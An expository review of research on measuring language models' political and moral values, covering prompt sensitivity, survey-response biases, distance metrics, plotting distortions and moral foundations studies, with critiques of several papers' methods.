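Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models on the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements, four levels of agreement and no neutral option. They found twelve earlier studies that had given models the test, ten of which had instructed the models to pick an option. Without that instruction, four OpenAI models gave one valid answer in total. The most compliant model, from Mistral, gave valid answers 76 per cent of the time. In 95 of a sample of 100 invalid replies, the model said it could not hold an opinion, and in 63 it argued both sides.

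The team then tried forcing an answer, even adding that the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-3.5 complied at least 81 per cent of the time, but the two GPT-4 versions hardly ever did. When the forced question was worded in ten nearly identical ways, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model always scored in the quiz's left-libertarian quarter, but their positions within it varied by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

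Finally, the team asked those two models for free text, such as a blog post taking a clear stance. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model agreed under most multiple-choice wordings and disagreed under most free-text wordings. Neither model did the reverse on any statement. This could reflect a response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with multiple-choice statements or of disagreeing in essays. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the quiz by arguing that models lean the same way on different political tests, but limits its conclusions to positions on the quiz. This is a fair defence of findings about a model's general direction, but not of findings about its exact position.

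Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, examined the probability that models assigned to each answer option instead of their written replies. They put 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Every model was biased for or against the option labelled A, and the smaller ones often chose A whatever it stood for. When the team shuffled the options and averaged over the different orders, the base models' answers were spread almost perfectly evenly across the options, as if picked at random. GPT-4's answers were not, but they were closer to the census results than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

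An even split is a sensible answer to some of these questions, since a model has no sex and no health insurance. But the team found a similar pattern with opinion questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. Every model they tested tended to look most similar to the groups whose answers were most evenly divided. So when a study finds that a model most resembles a particular group, the reason may be that the group's members disagree with each other more than members of other groups do.

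In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions with human answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options and varied whether the model replied with a number or with the option's text. Either change often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, so formatting alone could change which country a model appeared to resemble.

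The researchers also prompted the models to answer as people from particular countries. Even with prompts optimised by software, the average distance between model and human answers was 1.94 times the distance between human groups. With a simpler prompt from earlier research, the ratio was 6.14.

Offering a neutral option can change a model's answers. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they offered four options, none of them neutral. When "no preference" was available, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. This undermines the claim that the model openly ranks nationalities, but it doesn't prove that the model is impartial. Post-training may have taught it to choose a neutral option whenever one is available, and the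 forced choices may reveal a slight but real leaning.

### Newer models

In later tests, some changes to the prompt affected models' answers much more than others. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on questions from the World Values Survey and two other tests of values or politics. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer. This share averaged 0.888 when they reworded the instruction, 0.771 when they changed the option labels, and only 0.328 when they reordered the options.

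The last figure looks too low. On factual questions, the same models scored only 0.485 after reordering, though a model that can answer a question correctly should usually do so wherever the right option appears. Part of the drop may come from how the team matched the shuffled letters to their meanings.

The order of the answer options often matters much less for leading commercial models. *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian attitudes, found a correlation of 0.93 between models' scores with the options in the usual order and their scores with the order reversed. These scores are averages over many questions, so individual answers may have changed in ways that cancelled out. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies how models respond to pressure from users, found mostly small order effects on newer models. The exception was GPT-5 mini, whose answers shifted by as much as 23.3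 percentage points when yes and no were reordered.

Reversing the options or the scale can still change smaller models' answers substantially. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the options moved the average answers of a small Microsoft model by about a fifth of the scale. When Andersen and Dichas reversed the scale, the squared distance from the Norwegian average fell by about half for the two models that passed their checks in both directions. Liu and colleagues trained models on one group's survey answers and found that reversing the options usually reversed the effect of the training. These models seem to have learned, at least in part, to prefer certain numbers rather than the opinions next to them.

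### One respondent or many?

A model may agree with a statement in 70 of 100 runs. Comparing this with a country where 70 per cent of people agree makes sense only if the model is more like a population than one person.

The case for treating a model as a population starts with base models, which learn from text by millions of people. The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe them as able to play many characters instead of having one personality. On this view, the probabilities describe a range of possible speakers. The case for treating a model as one respondent is that post-training gives an assistant a default character, which is also what most users encounter. Röttger and colleagues place their models in between, because on some statements the models gave the same opinion under every wording, while on others they seemed to draw from a range of opinions.

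Repeated runs of the same prompt only estimate the model's answer probabilities for that prompt. A thousand runs make the estimate more precise but do not add respondents. The spread of answers also depends on a software setting called temperature. If the probabilities are 0.8 for "agree" and 0.2 for "disagree" at a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 the software squares and rescales them to about 0.94 and 0.06. At 0 it always picks "agree", so the runs look like a unanimous population even though the model has not changed.

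In real populations, answers to different questions are also correlated. Norwegians who score high on loyalty tend to score high on authority, with a correlation of 0.67 in the sample that Andersen and Dichas used. When they sampled each item separately from their models, such correlations fell towards zero because the draws were independent. The simulated answers can therefore match a country's percentages on every item even if none of the simulated respondents is plausible. It is safer to base claims about a model's own profile on treating it as one respondent whose answers vary.

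### What averaging can repair

The usual reply to the fragility studies is that nobody should rely on one prompt. Survey organisations already randomise the order of options for human respondents. In the World Values Survey benchmark, Johnson moved from single prompts to averages over sets of paraphrases, then corrected for the model's bias towards particular answers. With enough variants, the average becomes stable, and the spread around it shows how much the wording affects the answers.

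Averaging the results from both option orders cancels a simple position bias. Suppose a model picks the first of two options 60 per cent of the time, regardless of content. It agrees 60 per cent of the time when "agree" comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second, so the average is 50 per cent. But a model that responds to the content and is evenly split between the options would also average 50 per cent, so a researcher has to look at the results for each order to tell the two apart.

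The average also depends on which variants go into it. A set with mostly formal wordings may give a different result from one with mostly casual wordings, and there is no complete list of wordings from which to draw a fair sample. Andersen and Dichas average the two scale directions but don't claim that the midpoint is closer to the truth, because the midpoint would be wrong if the bias were stronger in one direction.

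Averaging also cannot correct a fault that all the variants share. Röttger and colleagues compared multiple-choice answers with free-text answers, taking the majority over ten wordings of each. The two sets of answers were still opposite on about a third of the statements.

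## How resemblance to a human population is calculated

Researchers measure how closely a model resembles different human groups by comparing their scores on the same questionnaire. Some measures compare two lists of average scores, while others compare the full spread of answers to each question. For the same data, the group closest to the model can depend on which measure researchers use.

### Comparing average scores

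Here are invented scores on five moral concerns, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Group B | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Model | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Group A puts care and fairness well above the other concerns. Group B gives all five nearly the same weight.

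The simplest measure is the sum of absolute differences, which adds up the gaps between matching scores without regard to their direction:

distance to A = 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 5.0

distance to B = 1.4 + 1.6 + 0.2 + 0.0 + 0.2 = 3.4

On this measure the model is closer to B. Centring subtracts each profile's own average from its scores. After centring, the model and group A both score +1.0, +1.0, −0.4, −0.6 and −1.0, while group B's scores become +0.2, 0, 0, 0 and −0.2. The model's distance is then 0 to A and 3.6 to B, so the nearest group changes from B to A even though the answers are the same.

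Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two profiles. It squares each gap, adds the squares and takes the square root:

d = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₅ − y₅)²]

Euclidean distance squares each gap, so large gaps get extra weight. Suppose one group differs from a model by 0.5 on four scores and another differs by 1.5 on a single score. The first group is farther from the model by the sum of absolute differences (2.0 versus 1.5) but closer by Euclidean distance (1.0 versus 1.5).

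Correlation measures whether two profiles rise and fall together. It multiplies the matching centred scores, adds the products and divides by the size of both centred profiles, which gives a number between −1 and 1:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two profiles' averages. The measures give these results for the invented example:

| Measure | Model and A | Model and B | Nearest |
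|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 5.0 | 3.4 | B |
| Euclidean distance | 2.24 | 2.14 | B |
| Sum of absolute differences, centred | 0 | 3.6 | A |
| Euclidean distance, centred | 0 | 1.67 | A |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.75 | A |

Like centring, correlation removes the overall level of the scores, but it also removes differences in how strongly respondents separate one concern from another. A group with scores of 3.10, 3.10, 2.96, 2.94 and 2.90 has a correlation of 1 with the model, although it hardly distinguishes between the five concerns. Correlations between such short profiles are unreliable too. Two sets of five scores drawn at random from a bell curve have about a one in five chance of correlating above 0.5.

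The model may score higher than A because it simply favours high numbers or because it really treats all five concerns as more serious. Whether A or B is the better match depends on which explanation is right, and the scores alone cannot show that.

Every measure in the table gives a gap of 0.5 the same weight on every score, even though that gap is more significant where people mostly agree than where they differ widely. One solution is to divide each gap by the standard deviation of the human scores, as *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does for a personality test with 603,322 human respondents. Scores can also overlap, as those for loyalty and authority do, so a general difference in traditionalism may be counted two or three times.

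### Comparing whole distributions

If half of a country's people answer 1 to a question and the other half answer 5, the average is 3. A model that always answers 3 has the same average, so comparing averages gives a distance of zero, even though nobody in the country answered 3.

Comparing only averages can make a model look much more human than it is. *Beyond Averages* (2026), a study of how well models reproduce survey results, found that models seemed to approximate people's answers about quantities well when judged by averages alone. The same models did worse than a simple statistical baseline when the researchers compared whole distributions.

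One way to compare distributions is Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let pᵢ be the share of people who chose option i, qᵢ the model's probability of choosing it, and mᵢ the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Options with a share of zero add nothing to their sum. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common, such as the divided country and the model that always answers 3. The formula adapts Kullback-Leibler divergence, an older measure that compares the two distributions directly and becomes infinite if the model might choose an option that nobody in the group chose.

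Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers 4, a model that always answers 5 and a model that always answers 1 both have a divergence of 1 from that country, although 5 is closer to 4.

Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, takes the order of the answers into account. It is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move. The model that always answers 5 is 1 step from the country that answers 4, and the model that always answers 1 is 3 steps away. For the divided country, half the answers must move up two steps and half must move down two, so the distance to the model that always answers 3 is 2.

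The drawback of Wasserstein distance is that it treats all steps as equal, so moving from "never justifiable" to the next option counts the same as a step in the middle of the scale. It also makes no sense for unordered options such as religions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used Kullback-Leibler divergence because most of their census questions had unordered answers.

Researchers usually apply these measures to one question at a time and average the results. This ignores which answers go together in the same person, and it combines differences in the average answer with differences in spread. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately. It measures the error in the average as a fraction of the scale, and the spread as the variance divided by the largest variance the scale allows.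 The evenly divided country has a spread of 1, and the model that always answers 3 has a spread of 0.

### Judging whether the nearest group is close

Any set of answers has a nearest human group, even answers picked at random. Whether a model is close to its nearest group depends on how far apart human groups are from each other. In the invented example, the sum of absolute differences between A and B is 4.0. The model's raw distance from B is 3.4, which is nearly as large, so "the model is most like B" would be true but misleading. After centring, A and B are 3.6 apart and the model is 0 from A, so the model does match A.

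It is also useful to compare a model's answers with random ones. On average over the census questions, the answers of every model that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested were closer to an even split across the options than to those of the US population or any of the 50 states. This may explain an earlier finding that base models' opinions were most like those of lower-income Americans, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. Of the income, political and religious groups in that survey, these had the most evenly divided answers.

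A researcher also has to decide whether to compare the model with individuals or with national averages. Two people from the same country often differ more than the averages of two countries do, because averaging cancels out most individual differences. A model can therefore be further from every country's average than any two countries' averages are from each other, and still answer much like some individuals. To account for this, the personality study reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of human respondents.

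Sampling error makes distances look larger than they are. If Atari and colleagues had surveyed another 205 people in the same country, the two samples would probably have differed by about 0.06 on each of the six moral foundations, for a total distance of about 0.34.

Researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate how much sampling error affects a ranking. They draw a new sample of the same size from each country's respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculate the distances. After a thousand rounds, Belgium might be nearest to the model in 400 and Argentina in 350, a difference too small to show which country the model resembles more. Researchers also need to resample the model's answers by making new draws from the set of prompts.

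*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares people with people to estimate how high a similarity score could reasonably be. The researchers set aside a fifth of their human respondents and scored them against the rest as if they were simulated. These real people scored only about 0.83, so a score of 0.80 would be very good for a model. The estimate is rough because the test group had 53 people, while each set of model answers had 100.

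### What two-dimensional plots distort

Papers often show resemblance in a plot where each dot is a person or a model. Plotting a profile of ten scores in two dimensions loses information, and what is lost depends on the method. Principal component analysis, the method behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, keeps only the two directions in which the data vary most.

t-SNE and UMAP instead try to keep each point near its original neighbours. t-SNE starts by turning the distances from each point into shares. A neighbour at distance d gets a share proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The software then arranges the dots so that nearness on the page matches these shares as well as possible.

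*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that t-SNE hides how far apart clusters are. Adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the shares t-SNE calculates, because it multiplies all the terms by the same factor, which cancels out. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 3 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76. t-SNE can produce the same plot from both sets of distances, even though the clusters are barely distinguishable in the second.

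t-SNE also pulls in outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that, in a large dataset, it can never show one point separated from the others by more than about 3.3 times their width, however distant the point really is. In a test with 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with the others, while principal component analysis kept most of them apart.

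UMAP had similar problems in their experiments. It drew nearly the same clusters for real genetic data and for an altered version whose clusters were much less separate. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) found that small changes in the data affected both t-SNE and UMAP, and that distances varied substantially more in UMAP plots than in t-SNE plots when the researchers resampled the data.

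Many of these failures involve data with far more dimensions than a value profile, and t-SNE reliably shows clusters that are round and well separated. A separate cluster of models in a plot may therefore be real, but the plot doesn't measure how far the models are from the human respondents. Researchers should calculate that distance from the original scores.

### Do models fall outside the human range?

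Zhang and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind, between 106 models (23 closed and 83 open) and about 95,000 human respondents to the most recent completed wave of the World Values Survey. The models answered 242 of the survey's questions in each of 625 invented situations. The situations combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank.

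The team then converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values. They used five AI models to label which values each question measured and kept the majority label. They put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where "very important" scored 1 and "not at all important" scored 0. A person's score for a value is their average across the questions assigned to it.

To compare a model with a country, the team treated each as a bell-shaped cloud in ten dimensions and used a version of Wasserstein distance:

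W² = ‖μₘ − μₕ‖² + Tr[Σₘ + Σₕ − 2(Σₘ^½ Σₕ Σₘ^½)^½]

The first part is the squared Euclidean distance between the model's average profile, μₘ, and the country's, μₕ. The rest measures how much the two clouds differ in size and shape, which the matrices Σₘ and Σₕ describe. Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For a single score, the whole formula simplifies to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

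The formula accounts for correlations between values, but not for features that a bell curve lacks. For example, in one population half the people might answer 2 and half answer 4, while in another three-quarters answer 3, an eighth answer 1 and an eighth answer 5. The formula gives a distance of zero between these populations because they have the same average and standard deviation.

The two countries furthest apart had a distance of 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. Differences in averages accounted for 91.9 per cent of the squared distance, and differences in the clouds' size and shape accounted for the rest. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less than any national population.

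The study also reports Euclidean distances from the average human profile. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the furthest at 1.505, GPT-5 was at 0.974 and Claude Opus 4.6 was at 0.608. The average distance between people was 0.527, and 20 of the 22 models in the table exceeded it. However, the team also sorted the survey's respondents into five clusters, and the centre of one, which contained a tenth of the respondents, was 0.691 from the human average. Six models, including both Claude models, were closer than that. So a model can lie outside the range of national averages and still be no further from the human average than many individuals are.

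The assignment of questions to values is the weakest part of the study. All five AI models assigned the question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, and the paper treats their agreement as a sign of high confidence. Yet friendship fits benevolence much better, and stimulation and conformity are in opposing parts of Schwartz's circle. Under this scoring, a model that calls friends very important is counted as valuing both excitement and obedience to social expectations. The study also measured the values of four of the five models that made the assignments.

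The human results look wrong too. Power has the second-highest score in the world population, after universalism, but it usually comes last or nearly last in research with Schwartz's own questionnaires. A cluster the paper calls "Quiet Conformist" has its highest scores on self-direction and stimulation. Researchers could check the scoring with the survey's fifth and sixth waves, which included ten items written for Schwartz's theory. They could calculate each respondent's values from those items and by the paper's method, then see whether the results agree.

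Some value scores may depend on very few questions. When the team tried to change two small models' values, every reported change in the power score was close to a multiple of one-sixth, as would be expected if that score were the average of two questions with four options each. With so few questions, a model that tends to choose the end of the scale could get an extreme score.

Mislabelled values do not explain the whole gap between people and models. If the team scored both in the same way, a difference in "stimulation" still reflects a difference in their answers, whatever the score measures. There is some doubt about whether it did, because the paper gives a different formula for each. The formula for models adds up the answers and counts some questions negatively, while the formula for people averages the answers without negating any. The published model scores lie between 0 and 1, so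 the team probably averaged those as well. But if it reversed some questions only for models, the averages would differ even if the answers were identical.

Differences in how models and people use the rating scale could also produce much of the gap, because neither formula centres the scores. If a model scored just 0.153 higher than a country on all ten values, which is less than half a step on a question with four options, the distance between them would be √(10 × 0.153²), or 0.484. The two most distant countries are equally far apart. The invented situations are another possible cause, because at most one of the 625 was free of all four pressures, while the human respondents answered without one. Repeating the comparison with centred scores and neutral prompts would show how much of the gap remains.

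The paper's query counts are also inconsistent. Asking 242 questions in 625 situations takes 151,250 queries per model, close to the stated 150,000. That makes about 16 million queries for 106 models, but the paper reports 31.8 million. The reported total is exactly 150,000 × 2 × 106, so the team may have asked every question twice, perhaps with and without step-by-step reasoning. Either total is ample, but it matters which answers went into the profiles, because the team found that reasoning changed the models' scores.

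A forced ranking avoids the problem of scale use. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people and 12 models sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from highest to lowest priority, with a fixed number in each column. Every ranking therefore had the same average and spread, but nobody could indicate that all the statements mattered a great deal. The team identified three shared viewpoints among the people and compared each model's average ranking with the viewpoint it matched best. The median correlation was only 0.143, and the highest was 0.332.

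These low correlations suggest that models and people differ in more than how they use a scale, but the models' rankings were not very stable, which limits how closely they can match people's. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its average rankings under the different wordings was 0.099 at one temperature setting and 0.302 at another.

There is fairly good evidence that models' answers often differ from those of any national population. Khan and colleagues found a similar gap with other questions and methods, even when they told the models to answer as people from particular countries. But the exact size of the gap in Zhang and colleagues' study is uncertain, as are the values they attribute to the models. Abels and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 4 31B, when asked to answer as a typical person, landed among the Catholic European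 countries on the two-dimensional cultural map. A model can land near those countries and still differ from every national population, because a map based on ten questions leaves out most of the differences that 242 questions can reveal.

### How much models vary

Eleven of the 21 models varied less than any country. However, the human figure measures how much people differ from each other, while the model figure measures how much one model varies across situations. A single person answering in 625 imaginary situations would probably also vary less than a whole country.

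The scoring further reduces the models' variation. Zhang and colleagues used each model's expected score on a question, which averages over the different answers it might give, while each person gave one actual answer.

Abels and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They described real World Values Survey respondents from ten countries to each model, asked for each person's likely answers to other questions, and combined its answer probabilities into a simulated population. The simulated populations still varied much less than the real ones, though describing individual people's values produced more variety than naming their country.

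A higher temperature makes the answers more varied but also pulls their average towards the middle of the scale. The team corrected for this with a second adjustment that kept the average fixed. The spread then came much closer to the spread of human answers, and the averages were no less accurate.

Other studies find that the lack of variety depends on the data and on how researchers ask for answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared models with people in four datasets and found that the models used fewer of the answer options on 75 to 99 per cent of questions. But in one dataset, the American National Election Studies, GPT-3's answers had a median standard deviation 0.99 times as large as people's. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) tested two ways of prompting models to reproduce US opinion polls. One matched the human standard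 deviations fairly accurately and was closer to the human distribution than the other in 77.3 per cent of 1,680 comparisons.

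## What moral foundations tests have found

The first studies to give language models a moral foundations questionnaire found that most of the models answered like political conservatives. By late 2025, a study of newer models had found a liberal lean. The studies used different tests, human samples and calculations as well as different models, so their results don't establish that AI companies trained their models to be less conservative.

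### Early models and their nearest groups

In 2023, Abdulhai and colleagues compared the default profiles of PaLM and four versions of GPT-3 with human scores on the MFQ. Their main text describes 50 runs per item, but the appendix describes six. The human scores came from 1,613 anonymous online volunteers, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean college students. Each sample had separate averages for liberals, moderates and conservatives, which made nine reference groups. They calculated the distance between a model and a group by adding up the absolute differences between their scores on the five foundations, each scored from 0 to 5.

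| Model | Nearest group | Distance | Next nearest group | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | American conservatives | 2.600 | Online conservatives | 3.230 |
| GPT-3 Curie | Korean conservatives | 3.500 | American moderates | 3.750 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | Online conservatives | 1.230 | Online moderates | 1.483 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | Korean moderates | 1.817 | Korean liberals | 1.833 |
| PaLM | Korean conservatives | 0.900 | Korean moderates | 0.933 |

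Four of the five models came closest to a conservative group, but most of them were nearly as close to a group with different politics. PaLM's distances to the two groups differ by only 0.033. Each foundation score averages six answers, so changing one answer by one point moves the score by 0.167, five times that difference. The Korean averages are also uncertain. If the 478 students split evenly into three political groups and their scores varied by a typical amount, the standard error of each group's average would be about 0.06 for each foundation.

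PaLM was also closer to moderates than to conservatives in the other two samples. Its distances from the two groups were 1.533 and 2.100 among American students, and 2.750 and 2.770 among the online volunteers. These results support the claim that PaLM answered much like Korean students who were not liberals, but not the claim that it is conservative.

The same problem affects most of the table. When a model's score lies between two groups' averages, changing one answer can move the model closer to one group and farther from the other. This can change the gap between the two distances by up to 0.333, which is more than the gap for any model except Babbage. Babbage was more than half a point per foundation away from its nearest group, so it didn't resemble any group very closely.

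The evidence that these models were unlike liberals is stronger. Liberals were the political group most distant from the model in 14 of 15 comparisons (five models, each compared with three samples). The exception was DaVinci3 in the Korean sample.

However, a model's scores can be far from those of liberals without the model having conservative values. Liberals rate care and fairness much higher than the other foundations, while conservatives rate all five more evenly. A model that barely distinguishes between the foundations will therefore tend to look conservative. For example, a respondent who answered 3 to every item would score lower than the average moderate American on care and fairness and higher on loyalty, authority and purity. This looks like a conservative profile even though the respondent ignored the items.

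DaVinci2's default profile was highest on fairness and care and lowest on authority, but it was flatter than a typical liberal's. Abdulhai and colleagues also put one of 50 random passages of dialogue from books before the questionnaire to test whether unrelated text would change the scores. GPT-3's fairness and loyalty scores stayed fairly stable, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores were steadier overall. Such stability rules out pure noise, but a model that gave similar ratings to everything could be just as stable.

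Telling DaVinci2 that it was politically conservative increased its distance from the online conservatives it supposedly resembled by default, from 1.230 to 2.437. This was partly because the model then gave less weight to fairness, which real conservatives rate highly. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data. If so, its default profile did not come from that caricature.

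In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a very different kind of model. They tested relatives of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that people mostly use to classify text. They paired each MFQ item with each possible answer and had the model calculate the probability that the answer followed from the item, rather than asking it for a rating. Then they combined these probabilities into scores. They left out the GPT models because their answers can vary at random and depend on the order of examples in the prompt.

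Most of these classifiers scored higher on authority, loyalty and purity than the average politically moderate American. The researchers concluded that the moral beliefs models absorb from text may differ considerably from people's own. That is possible, but a respondent who answers 3 to everything would also score higher than moderate Americans on all three. The result would be more convincing if the classifiers separated the foundations as sharply as people do.

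### Newer models and concrete scenes

Kirgis found the opposite in November 2025 with 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The models rated how wrong the acts were in 116 moral foundations vignettes. For each vignette, Kirgis subtracted the average human rating from each model's rating, then averaged the differences for each foundation and company.

On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models were especially lenient. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis suggests that scenes like this may put loyalty in conflict with honesty, which companies train their models to value. A model could then rate the joke as less serious because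 it approves of candour, without having a liberal view of loyalty in general.

This result is harder to explain by a simple response bias than the earlier results were. A habit of choosing high numbers would raise the ratings for every foundation, but these models were harsher than people on some foundations and more lenient on others.

A tendency to use the ends of the scale could still explain these results. The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did, and most gave almost 0 to breaches of mere convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. If people already rate care violations as worse than loyalty violations, a model that exaggerates differences would rate care violations too high and loyalty violations too low. Comparing models with people on care and loyalty scenes that people consider equally wrong would distinguish this tendency from a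 real difference in priorities.

Kirgis also analysed the words that models used to justify their ratings, measuring how close each word's meaning is to an axis between opposites such as harm and care. xAI's models used the language of care and fairness less than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did, which broadly matched the differences in their ratings. This makes it less likely that the ratings differ only because of quirks in how models choose numbers, although a model may write a justification to fit a rating it has already given.

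Within most companies, the larger and more capable models were farther from the human average. The newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were especially far from it, showing less concern for loyalty and authority than the average person. Kirgis inferred this from a two-dimensional plot with only two to six models per company. The appendix describes the plotted data as 16 sets of answers to 100 scenes, but the main text reports 21 models and 116 scenes. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind today's best, so the trend may not have continued.

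The human comparison also has a problem. Clifford and colleagues' sample included nobody over 40 and had equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, although Kirgis describes it as nationally representative of American adults. Since older Americans tend to be more conservative, the models may be even further from the average American adult on loyalty, authority and sanctity than Kirgis's study suggests.

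### Why training alone cannot explain the reversal

Post-training could have made models more liberal. Companies use it to discourage cruel or discriminatory replies, and this could raise scores on care and fairness. But the three studies have too little in common to show that it did:

| | Abdulhai and colleagues | Pellert and colleagues | Kirgis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3 and PaLM | BERT-type classifiers | 21 chatbot models |
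| Test | MFQ | MFQ | Moral Foundations Vignettes |
| Human sample | Online volunteers and American and Korean students, by politics | Moderate Americans | Americans aged 18 to 40, balanced by politics |
| Calculation | Total distance from each group | Scores beside the human average | Average difference on each foundation, above or below |

The change of test matters because models' judgments of particular acts in the vignettes do not always match their answers about principles on the MFQ. People's fairness scores on the vignettes are also almost unrelated to their politics. A model that condemns cheating there is therefore not showing a specifically liberal concern, even though Kirgis counts care and fairness as liberal foundations.

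The choice of human sample alone can change a model's political label. Andersen and Dichas compared their models with 1,282 Norwegians from a web panel in 2021. The Norwegians' total scores for loyalty, authority and purity were 5 to 7 points below their scores for care and fairness. The average moderate American's scores for loyalty and authority are only about 4 points below those for care and fairness. A model that matched the average Norwegian on those foundations would therefore look somewhat liberal beside the average moderate American.

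The findings also depend on how a model's scores are compared with people's. A distance measures how far apart the scores are, but not which are higher, and the choice of distance formula can change which group is nearest. Abdulhai and colleagues reported which of nine groups a model was closest to overall. Kirgis reported whether models were above or below one average on each foundation, without comparing them with liberals and conservatives separately.

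Comparing models within a study removes some of these problems. Abdulhai and colleagues gave DaVinci2 and DaVinci3 the same questionnaire and compared both with the same human respondents. The nearest political group was conservatives for DaVinci2 and moderates for DaVinci3. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback, which researchers believed OpenAI had used for DaVinci3, may have corrected a slight conservative bias. The detailed distances partly support that idea. The nearest group changed from conservatives to moderates in both student samples, but remained conservatives in the online sample.

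The paper also says that DaVinci3 moved away from human populations in general, but in its own figures DaVinci3 was farther than DaVinci2 from only three of the nine groups, closer to five and equally far from one. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback training.

A better design compares the base and post-trained versions of the same models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models from four families, examining the models' internal states instead of questionnaire answers. They fed the models scenes about one foundation and scenes about the others, then took the difference between the average internal states for the two sets. This difference gives a direction in the model's internal space that represents a foundation such as loyalty. To see whether these directions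 applied outside the scenes, they tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

They found that models learn to distinguish the foundations in pre-training and that post-training then selectively changes how the models represent them. This doesn't show that post-training moves a model's answers from conservative to liberal. To test that, researchers would have to give the same questionnaire to each model before and after post-training and compare both sets of answers with those of the same people. Kirgis says the 2025 study cannot show where in training the differences arose, although the clustering of models by company fits an explanation based on post-training.

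### Profiles in other languages

Most of this evidence comes from questions in English. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the MFQ-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo in eight languages, 100 times in each. The prompts did not assign the models a nationality, so the results are default profiles. Strict instructions told the models to pick an option and banned words such as "cannot" and "however".

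The models' scores varied by language, which suggests that they weren't simply applying English-speaking norms everywhere. GPT-3.5's average care score was 4.70 across English, French, Spanish and Russian but 4.07 across Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. Its proportionality score differed even more, at 4.23 for the first group and 3.30 for the second. Aksoy calls the first group WEIRD and the second non-WEIRD, and interprets the differences as possible cultural bias.

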